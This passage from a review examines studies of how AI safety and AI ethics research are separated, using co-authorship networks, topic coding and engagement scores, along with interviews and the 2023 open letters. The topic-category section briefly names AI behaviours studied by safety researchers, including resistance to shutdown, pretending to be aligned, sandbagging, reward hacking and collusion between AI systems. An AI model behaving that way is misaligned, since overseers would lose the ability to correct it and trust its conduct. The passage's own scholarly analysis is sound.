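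They describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That cannot be right if they applied their own labels strictly. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both authors' scores, so at least one of them would become mixed. Strict labels would therefore allow no links between the two groups, but the reported rates imply that about 17 in 100 links are of this kind.

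The three rates match a network of exactly two groups to the last decimal place, so mixed authors do not seem to form a third group in the calculation. Roytburg and Miller may have assigned each mixed author to the field that their keywords favoured, or they may have left mixed authors out and counted joint papers from outside the 6,442. They do not say which in the paper or its appendix. If they assigned mixed authors to a field, about half of the supposedly exclusive researchers used both vocabularies. If they left them out, the headline figure omits half of the people who published repeatedly.

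The comparison with shuffled labels has another weakness, because the same papers produce both the links and the labels. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and moves both their scores towards safety. Co-authors will therefore tend to have matching labels even if nobody prefers to work with people from their own field.

Shuffling field labels among authors can make people seem to prefer co-authors from their own field even when they don't, because co-authors' labels depend partly on the papers they share. Suppose everyone has written three papers, each paper's field was decided by a coin toss, and people belong to the field of most of their papers. Two people who share one paper will have the same label 62.5% of the time, and two who share two papers will match 75% of the time. Shuffling the authors' labels would reduce both figures to 50%. A fairer null model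 would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

The observed rate of 83% is still higher than either figure in this example, and errors in the keyword labels would tend to hide real separation. Researchers in each field therefore probably do favour co-authors from their own field, but by less than the gap between 83% and 51% suggests. It is also unclear whether this separation is unusual, because Roytburg and Miller did not measure a comparable pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, where researchers may also co-author mostly within their own field.

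Links between papers look less segregated. Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links papers with a shared author, and found a homophily of 71.2%. By the same arithmetic, about 29 in every 100 links join a safety paper to an ethics paper. They attribute the difference to a small number of authors who publish in both fields, although by their own count such authors are the majority of those who publish more than once.

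### How far apart the fields are

Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors can reach each other through a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben with Chloe, Ana can reach Chloe in two steps.

| Steps, at most | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
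| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller take this as confirmation that the fields are structurally separate. The difference is statistically significant, but the shuffled figure has the same weakness as before, because shuffling removes any correlation between co-authors' labels.

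Within five co-authorship steps, safety researchers can reach ethics researchers more often than ethics researchers can reach each other. Roytburg and Miller find a gap between the fields by comparing the 16.9% rate for cross-field pairs with 19.3%, the average of the two within-field rates. The high rate among safety researchers raises that average. At seven steps, the gap shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

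Pairs of researchers from different fields are the hardest to connect only at three co-authorship steps. Researchers' closest colleagues thus tend to come from their own field. At longer distances, the boundary between the fields matters less than how well connected each field is internally. Ethics researchers come from law, philosophy and social science as well as computing, which may explain why their network is looser, although Roytburg and Miller did not test this.

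### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a small group of brokers. For pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, they found the shortest chain of co-authors linking the two and recorded who was on it. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. The paper's abstract attributes the second figure to 5% of papers, but the results in the body are about authors.

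They then removed the authors with the most links, in steps of 50, and measured again. After they removed 100, the share carried by the top 1% was zero. Their results contradict their claim that connectivity falls at a rate that "far outpaces the decay in our null models".

| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, links rewired | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, links rewired |
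|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share carried by the top 1% falls to zero in both null models as well. This is probably a side effect of the method, since 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, and removing the 100 best-connected authors would be expected to remove them all. After 200 removals, the share carried by the top 5% falls least in the real network, by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links.

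The figures before any removals are more informative. When Roytburg and Miller rewired the links, 38.3% of the chains ran through the top 1% of authors, so real collaboration depends more on a few people than a random network with equally busy authors would. When they kept the links but shuffled the field labels, the share was still 52.9%. Chains between almost any two sets of authors in this network run through the same busy people, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points to the top 1%'s share.

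The share of chains that pass through certain people also doesn't measure how many chains there are. If a prominent professor left the network, some safety and ethics researchers might lose their only connection to each other, while others would still be linked by another chain of the same length. The professor's share would fall to zero in either case, so it doesn't show whether the fields have been separated.

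The change in homophily is better evidence that well-connected authors matter. When Roytburg and Miller removed 400 authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of links between the fields fell from about 17% to 9%. Prolific authors evidently collaborate across the fields more than others do. But those 400 authors are nearly 9% of the network, and nothing is likely to remove them all at once.

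When Roytburg and Miller published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they dropped the abstract's sentence on how removing a few authors increases segregation. They still describe the connection as extremely fragile in the body.

A much smaller project on AI safety alone also points to the importance of brokers. Doctoral students in social science built a co-authorship network from 200 safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, and posted it online as a draft for readers to correct. They chose the papers by hand, starting from well-known work and checking their selection against experts' reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students gave each link less weight the more authors a paper had, to keep papers with very long author lists from dominating the network.

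More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than a tenth of the authors changed or combined institutions across their papers, but they make up over 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest chains of co-authorship between other people. Part of this result is automatic, because an author with only one paper cannot connect two otherwise separate teams and has little chance to show a change of employer. The students also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced many papers but were less central to the network than leading universities, which suggests that the companies' researchers work mostly with one another.

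These results are preliminary. Readers objected that 200 papers is too few and that the selection favours work a particular community already considers important. One reader pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might help explain why universities look so central. The students agreed that this needs checking and added that fellows may list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, which would have the same effect. They plan to compare their results with a larger, less selective collection. Their network has no comparison group from AI ethics, so it cannot be used to measure the distance between the fields. It does suggest that safety researchers also depend on a few brokers to connect them with each other. If so, the brokers in Roytburg and Miller's network are weak evidence of a special problem between safety and ethics.

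### Reading, citation and influence

Co-authorship is a narrow measure of contact between fields. Raji and Dobbe engaged in detail with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by matching its problems to real accidents, but they wrote without any of its six authors, so a co-authorship network would show no connection between the two papers. Conversely, two people on a long author list may have contributed separate parts and never discussed each other's views. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their results measure social and institutional separation and not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange.

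Other methods can show some of what co-authorship data miss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers say about the other field, and classed 95.4% of their collection as disengaged from it. This separation differs from a lack of co-authorship, since a mixed team can write a paper that never mentions the relationship between the fields. Citations would show which work from one field is used in the other. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* describes a project to map citations as well as co-authors and institutions, using philosophy and humanities databases along with preprints. The project covers only AI ethics, so a similar map of safety research would be needed to show how much each field draws on the other.

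A co-authorship network also cannot explain why people work apart. Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments lie behind the separation. The distraction argument is that focusing on extinction risk draws attention and money away from present harms. The scoping argument is that ethics researchers often recommend justice or inclusion, for example, in terms too general for an engineer to build into a model. But the same network could arise among people who have never heard either argument and simply work with colleagues from their own department. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields share many topics.

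They propose three remedies. The first is shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat demographic groups fairly. The second is shared methods. Ethics researchers could audit systems for bias using safety researchers' tools for examining the inner workings of models, and safety researchers could adopt methods for involving the public when they decide which human values a system should follow. The third is joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This requirement would lower homophily even if the co-authors divided the work and never read each other's sections.

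## What the papers are about and whether they discuss each other

While Roytburg and Miller looked at author lists, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what each paper is about and whether its authors address the other field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the conferences AIES and FAccT, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and a list of 35 laboratories and other researchers. Like Roytburg and Miller, they compare AI ethics with AI safety as a whole, not just with alignment.

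### How they sorted the papers by topic

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh developed their categories in three rounds, starting from the words and clusters that stood out in each collection. They grouped narrow categories, such as reward hacking or gaps in legal liability, under broader headings from earlier work. They ended up with 60 narrow categories of risk and 79 of mitigation (proposed ways to reduce a risk) for ethics, and 56 and 70 for safety.

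One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,555 papers in random order and gave each paper up to three categories. The annotator did this once using only the category list for the paper's own field, to show which topics that field covers, and once using both lists together. The combined list shows when a paper from one field fits a category from the other, such as an ethics paper on data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). No one else labelled the papers for comparison, so the topic counts depend on one person's reading of the abstracts.

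### What each field studies

The most common risk label in the ethics papers was "bias in automated decision-making", which the annotator applied 843 times. The next most common were a lack of suitable ways to measure fairness (319), systems that encode human values incorrectly (195), biased internal representations (172), and gaps in liability and accountability (161). Some subjects that often come up in public criticism of AI are rare in these papers. Of about 4,100 labels, 35 were for energy use, data centres, electronic waste and unequal effects of climate change combined, and 15 were for job losses and wage polarisation.

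The safety papers are spread more evenly across categories. The most common, with 282 labels, is "suboptimal modeling choices", which is ordinary engineering. Other categories include robots and other machines operating in the real world (154 labels), wrongly specified goals or rewards (145), inputs unlike the training data (140), and unsafe exploration (138).

Six categories come closest to Bostrom's argument about machines that seek power:

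- goals such as acquiring resources, which serve almost any other goal (120)
- recursive self-improvement (37)
- resistance to shutdown (34)
- pretending to be aligned during training (33)
- training that produces a system with a goal of its own (14)
- sandbagging (13)

Together they account for 251 of about 3,500 labels, or 7%. That is a small share, given that the collection deliberately included MIRI, Redwood Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which all work on advanced AI. But the labels record the risk mentioned in an abstract, not the author's motive. Someone may study a model's inner workings because they fear an AI takeover and not say so in the abstract.

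Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked for subjects that only one field studies. Ethics researchers are nearly alone in studying software that manages workers, data collected without consent, the difference between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is, and recourse, which is a person's ability to get an automated decision changed. Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying how outsiders could tamper with an agent's reward signal, collusion between AI systems, and language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. In general, ethics researchers mostly study injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers try to anticipate what a system's capabilities could lead to.

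### The 2025 review of safety papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed only safety research. Their search ended in November 2023, so the review leaves out later work. They included papers whose stated motive was a clear need for safe AI and whose contributions were useful beyond a single application. The most common method was building and testing algorithms, such as classifiers that tolerate mislabelled data. Simulations for training safer agents were also common. About 10% of the papers contained mathematical proofs, often without experiments, and few involved tests of physical machines in real settings. The papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest of the eight risk groups.

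Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, estimated that roughly two-thirds of papers propose or test concrete safeguards. She argued that governments should therefore treat AI safety as the latest branch of safety engineering, after aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Her proposals include compulsory tests of whether systems in safety-critical uses can withstand attack, a confidential database of near misses, similar to aviation's, and independent bodies that audit models and try to replicate companies' claims.

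She considered the objection that repairs to present systems will not carry over to a superintelligent one, and replied that aircraft inspection also improved gradually, over decades of learning from failures. That is a good answer for failures that people survive and can study, but it does not address the case that worries researchers such as Yudkowsky, in which the first serious failure leaves nobody able to correct the next one.

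The review's largest risk group was noisy data and unusual inputs. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 collection ranks sixth of eight by number of labels, behind groups such as poor specification and lack of monitoring. Changes in research priorities since 2023 may explain part of the difference. The newer collection also includes preprints from the laboratories, which the older search mostly missed.

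### Shared subjects and different questions

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven subjects that both fields study: interpretability, wrongly specified systems, benchmarks and reproducibility, governance, openness about data, changes in data over time, and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields usually ask different questions about these subjects.

Researchers in both fields want to know why a model produced a given output. In a 2019 paper at the FAccT conference, Ustun, Spangher and Liu studied whether people rejected by a simple scoring model can get a better result by changing things within their control. Even an accurate explanation is useless for this if it mentions only the applicant's age, which the applicant can't change. Safety researchers more often want explanations that developers can use. For example, Mehrbod and colleagues traced circuits (parts that work together on a task)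 inside a language model to detect jailbreaking, an attempt to get around a model's safeguards.

The two fields differ in a similar way on governance, as their work on audits shows. In ethics, Radiya-Dixit and Neff audited police use of facial recognition to assess whether the police are accountable for it. They judged the technology together with the institution that uses it. In safety, Manheim and colleagues argued for boards that would set audit standards independently of the companies being audited, to make audits of AI developers in general more trustworthy. Overall, ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability, and safety papers treat it mainly as a way to keep systems reliable throughout their use.

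The two fields' papers match most closely in research on learning human values. In a paper from the safety collection, Laidlaw and Russell studied how a machine can infer people's preferences from their decisions, and found that decisions made under uncertainty can be more informative. They assumed that the machine should follow those preferences and focused on inferring them accurately. In an ethics paper, Varshney disputed the idea that there is a single set of values to learn. He wrote that the values for a large language model (LLM) should come from "the communities in which the LLM will be deployed." A method could infer preferences perfectly and still not meet this standard if it learned them from people outside those communities.

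The language of the two fields has also been converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that represents each paper as a point, with papers of similar meaning close together, and found that the two collections have moved closer over the years. Safety papers have moved further towards the average ethics paper than ethics papers have towards the average safety paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, which would account for some of the convergence.

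### Engagement and integration

Papers on the same subject don't always acknowledge each other's field, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated every paper on two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into a single framework. An ethics paper on training chatbots from human feedback gets 1 for engagement if it never mentions safety research as a field, even though safety researchers use the same technique. A paper that attacks the other field may score 4 for engagement and 1 for integration.

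High and low scores combine into four engagement modes. Some of the counts by field below follow from percentages that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 1,704 | 1,688 | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
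| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Coexistence means that authors use ideas from both fields without discussing how the fields relate. Huang and colleagues, for instance, started from the view that developers should not decide alone how a language model behaves. They ran a public deliberation as a method of alignment but said little about safety researchers' concerns.

Papers that try to bridge the two fields discuss the relationship directly. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in 2020 that dividing research into "near-term" and "long-term" creates confusion and adds to conflict. Stix and Maas proposed that scholars keep their separate views but cooperate on selected policies that both camps want, even if for different reasons.

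Of the confrontational papers, 26 are from ethics and six are from safety. One ethics paper calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns", because a system would have to work before it could work too well. Another urges policymakers to ignore "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". The safety examples are milder. One rejects the project of building machines that are full moral agents, and another defends, on philosophical grounds, the claim that language models might have beliefs. Neither attacks research into fairness or accountability. Much of the dispute in these papers is about how capable AI can become.

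Outright rejection is rare even among the 163 papers not classified as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 positions in these papers on particular risks and remedies. About 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified or conditional, and 17 positions (1.4%) were rejections. The harsher exchanges take place elsewhere, partly on social media. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, for example, published their critique of the ideologies behind advanced AI in a journal outside the ethics collection.

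The 95.4% figure for disengagement includes papers that simply don't mention the other field, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with it. Leaving AI takeover out of a paper on fairness metrics, for example, is not a refusal to discuss it. Disengaged papers can also cover the other field's subjects. When the annotator could choose from both lists, 28% of the categories assigned to disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17% of those assigned to disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list. There is also no baseline from other pairs of neighbouring fields, and most technical papers in any field probably don't mention the neighbouring one.

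### Why values cross over and robustness does not

Papers that bridge the two fields or confront the other field focus on which values AI should serve and how people should govern it. Mismatch between AI and human values is a substantial subject in 42% of coexistence papers, 38% of confrontation papers and 34% of bridging papers. Technical work on robustness almost never involves both fields.

The difference probably arises because anyone who tries to make a system follow human values must first decide whose values to use and what to do when people disagree. These are standard questions in ethics, so an alignment researcher who leaves them out still takes a position on them. An ethics researcher can accept the aim and argue for a better answer, as Varshney does, or reject the premises behind it.

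Robustness researchers usually have a goal that nobody disputes. For example, a program should still recognise a stop sign in a photograph after someone changes a few pixels. The researchers can measure progress without asking who benefits from the program. Papers in either field that don't engage with the other typically take their goal as given in the same way.

The scoring rules also explain part of the result. A language model scored the papers, and its instructions said that combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique, or showing that poor robustness leads to discrimination, was not enough to count as integrating the fields. Yet the annotator gave 78 labels in the ethics collection to work on fairness under changing data. A hiring program may treat men and women equally among last year's applicants but stop doing so when a different mix of people applies, and preventing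 this is a problem of robustness as well as fairness. Researchers evidently do use techniques from the other field, even if they seldom discuss that field.

Papers that discuss the relationship between the fields name discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42% to 50% across the three engaged modes, compared with 35%), but they offer methods for fairness less often (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). Transparency shows a similar pattern. These individual differences are not statistically significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of comparisons, though they point the same way in every engaged mode.

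### How reliable the counts are

This study assigns each paper to a field by where it came from. The list of laboratories includes Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, which publish on every part of machine learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh meant to include only work related to safety, but their collection contains *Consistency Models*, a paper on generating images faster. They use it as an example of the risk of malicious deepfakes. The collection also contains a paper on learning rates and another on helping models read long documents. Such papers would hardly ever discuss AI ethics, so including them raises the share of papers that don't engage with it.

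The ethics collection has the opposite problem, because AIES also publishes safety research. A 2025 AIES paper on the mathematics and philosophy of mechanistic interpretability counts as ethics because of its venue, but it might have counted as safety if it had appeared on a laboratory's website. Both collections also leave out the online forums where many alignment researchers argue with their critics.

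The language model that scored the papers had to give quotations and reasons along with its scores. People then scored 272 of the papers for comparison. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the people reviewed the disagreements against the model's reasons. Some of that rise may come from people correcting their mistakes, but reading a confident explanation also makes it easier to give in. The lower figures are therefore a better test of whether people and the model apply the scales the same way when they work independently.

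Scoring errors matter much more for the rare modes than for the overall result. If the model had wrongly scored 1% of the disengaged papers, that would be 34 papers, more than the entire confrontation group. The conclusion that most papers do not discuss the other field would hold even if the error rate were several times higher. The balance between coexistence, bridging and confrontation might change, but the confrontation group has 26 ethics papers and six safety papers, a gap wide enough to suggest a real difference.

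### Problems the two fields could work on together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers connect the two fields by working on shared problems, without first settling their philosophical differences. They suggest five opportunities to do this, based on a language model's coding of the 163 engaged papers. Nobody checked this coding against an independent human reading, so the suggestions are better treated as ideas to investigate than as measured results.

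The largest opening for joint work is the question of what tests of AI systems can prove. About three-quarters of the engaged papers in each field discuss the evidence behind claims about safety. Eriksson and colleagues, writing from the ethics side, complain that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Levinstein and Herrmann, writing from the safety side, found that tools meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. In both cases, a test may not measure what its name suggests. A joint account of which claims each test can support would be useful to anyone who audits these systems.

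Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Weidinger and colleagues reported that some methods for reducing toxic language also bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone. Only about four of the 163 papers treat such interactions as a main subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of them, including who is harmed.

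Six papers address risks from many AI systems acting together. Safety researchers point out that agents that are safe individually may still produce bad results together. Ethics researchers point out that agents with the same components may all fail in the same way at once. If a hundred employers use hiring tools built on the same model, they could all reject an applicant whom the model misjudges.

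There is more work on public oversight. Among papers that aim to bridge the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss it, compared with one of the 21 from ethics, even though ethics researchers have long studied audits. Researchers in every mode also worry that competition between developers weakens safety. They disagree mostly about whether any agreement to cooperate could be credible and enforceable.

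The remaining opening for shared work is on open models, where it seems least likely to end the dispute. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and modify it. Safety researchers tend to stress misuse, while ethics researchers ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Joint experiments could measure how easily someone can remove a published model's safeguards, but they could not settle how much misuse is worth accepting to keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

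Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh study problems that both fields might share and set aside conflicts where one side's gain is the other's loss. They accept that in such conflicts, confrontation may do more good than a compromise that weakens regulation. They also leave out funding and the politics of each community, which may be the main causes of confrontation. For researchers who want to cooperate, they suggest joint doctoral programmes, shared standards of peer review, and teams from both fields that look for weaknesses in AI systems. They also want a common vocabulary for disagreement, so people can tell when they differ over facts and when over values.

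## Interviews, histories and public exchanges

Counts of papers and co-authors show that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work apart, but explain little about why. Other researchers have looked for reasons by observing these communities, interviewing their members and reading what they wrote about each other. Most of these sources cover AI safety as a whole or its work on existential risk, and few treat alignment separately.

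### How the AI safety community formed

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through his FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed, who was soon studying the subject at Princeton, had often met people with these interests as a graduate student at Berkeley. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said they had been a tight-knit group outside the mainstream, and that she had wanted to see how the money would affect their influence. FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community kept growing.

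Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024; preprint late 2023), call this group an epistemic community, meaning one that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They mainly argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. They describe a typical student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make those models safer. Such a student gets friends, career advice and reading from much the same people, and might never meet anyone who works on fairness.

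Money also drew in people from outside. The Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching to do research. Ahmed found that the professors thought of this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Taking the money is therefore poor evidence that someone shared the funder's beliefs.

Career advice probably did more to keep the fields apart. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described 80,000 Hours, a career service for effective altruists that ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. When her team began its research, the service argued that many people already worked on AI ethics and almost nobody worked on preventing extinction. Anyone who applied those criteria would choose safety over ethics, even with no objection to ethics. Ahmed now considers safety well funded and no longer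 neglected, so the same criteria might favor a different field today.

The recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They posted research on the forums without peer review and built on each other's posts quickly, because they thought the problem was urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. One strength they gave up was review by strangers. An ethics researcher who referees a safety paper for a conference can object to its assumptions before publication, but few ethics researchers read the forums.

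*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues and emphasises the community's reliance on trust and reputation. This risks a monoculture, in which people who learned from the same sources overlook the same mistakes. To counter this, the paper proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their research materials and the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Outsiders could then check a claim without trusting the person who made it.

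Ahmed also told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to play down a project's connection to effective altruism or not mention it. This shows that some members managed what outsiders knew about them, but it is less clear why. They may have wanted to hide an agenda, or thought the name would put people off a project that had little to do with the movement.

Ahmed and her colleagues also ran an interview study on what working on alignment involves. In the Overthink conversation, she described most of her interviewees as "very earnest". Some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists, and she had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they only liked the community. Her own evidence therefore suggests that the group doesn't share a single set of beliefs. Interviews are still limited evidence of motive, because people may not know why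 they chose a career or may prefer a flattering explanation.

An interviewer's questions also affect what the answers can show. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview series published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asked safety researchers to imagine a world that had avoided catastrophe and explain how. It also asked which work would most reduce existential risk. The answers can show how people reason once they take the danger seriously, but not how many safety researchers take it seriously.

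Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their analysis, so they cannot show which of these habits are specific to AI safety. AI ethics researchers have also set up their own channels. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on power in AI. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that Burrell had asked around for unpublished papers, some of which earlier reviewers had thought too negative about the computing community. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. Their findings may well be right, but they too turned to sympathetic colleagues when mainstream venues resisted.

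The nearest counterpart on the ethics side is *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, artists, activists and others. People who relied on scholarly authority, automated tools or numbers in their ethics work won some acceptance, while those who argued from their own lived experience did not. This helps explain some of the resentment between the fields. Someone who has watched colleagues discount first-hand accounts of discrimination as too subjective will find it galling to see forecasts about machines that don't exist yet taken seriously.

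### The letters of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the total later passed 30,000. In the letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signers asked whether people should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

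The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had argued that large language models string likely words together without reference to meaning and reproduce prejudice from their training text. The four replied on 31 March in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves. But they thought the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good advice. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

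They also objected to the letter's source. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation and associated it with a future in which "radically enhanced posthumans" colonise space. In an interview for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter put forward priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", which is a good objection regardless of one's view of the institute.

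Despite their disagreement, the letter and the reply both express distrust of technology companies and support some of the same rules, as the two camps do in general. They differ on which dangers the discussion should focus on, and the reply also expresses distrust of the people behind the letter. A signature on the letter shows that someone was willing to endorse the text, but reveals little about which dangers concerned that person most. Some of the 30,000 signers may have worried chiefly about jobs or propaganda and hardly at all about superintelligence.

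Earlier events help explain the tone. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team, and both lost their jobs there during the conflict over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, although Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Bristow and colleagues list such treatment among the ethics side's grievances. People's careers had suffered because they raised present harms, often at companies that later spent heavily on the concerns of alignment researchers, so a letter that used the "Stochastic Parrots" paper to support a warning about future minds must have seemed like an appropriation.

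A second statement, one sentence long, followed on 30 May. Its signers wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the most advanced systems. Critics asked why executives would warn the world about their own products. Bristow and colleagues described several ways the executives could benefit. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It gives executives a leading role in discussions of regulation, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It also draws attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance.

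These benefits are plausible, but they are weak evidence of insincerity because they would exist whether or not the executives believed what they signed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed, and he had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger. The argument about corporate benefit is more useful as a warning to sincere people that they may unintentionally help a company escape scrutiny.

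By July journalists were describing a split between the two camps, and Bender responded with an essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". The word "schism" implies that the two groups once belonged together, and she denied that they had. The history mostly supports her on this point, although machine ethics can be counted as a forerunner of both fields. But separate origins do not show that the groups have nothing to learn from each other.

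Bristow and colleagues quote Bender as saying that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". This shrewdly explains how a comfortable person might come to neglect wrongful arrests, but it does not bear on whether the danger of extinction is real, because a privileged person can be right about a risk.

Bristow and colleagues also collected complaints from people on the alignment side, who thought ethics researchers dismissed future uncontrollable systems without sound arguments and used insults instead, such as "spicy autocorrect" for language models or comparisons with religion. Some said that colleagues had punished them socially or professionally for raising the subject in good faith. They compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, which helps explain why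 ethics researchers felt belittled. They also disputed the distraction argument, which researchers have since tested with experiments and surveys. The writer Steven Byrnes called such arguments a thinly disguised fight over group status and politics. Alignment researchers objected when critics made similar claims about their motives.

### The dispute over "TESCREAL"

The most ambitious attempt to explain AI safety through its ideas comes from Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before becoming a critic of it. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds far beyond today's limits. Extropians and cosmists hope for new kinds of minds that will spread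 through space. Singularitarians expect a machine more intelligent than any human. Rationalists, in this sense, are members of a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) try to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what humans can do. Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested in such companies, but not why anyone founded them. On this account, the people who warned most loudly about superintelligence also helped start the race to build it. Hassabis and Shane Legg had been involved with TESCREAL ideas before they started DeepMind, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and others interested in AGI.

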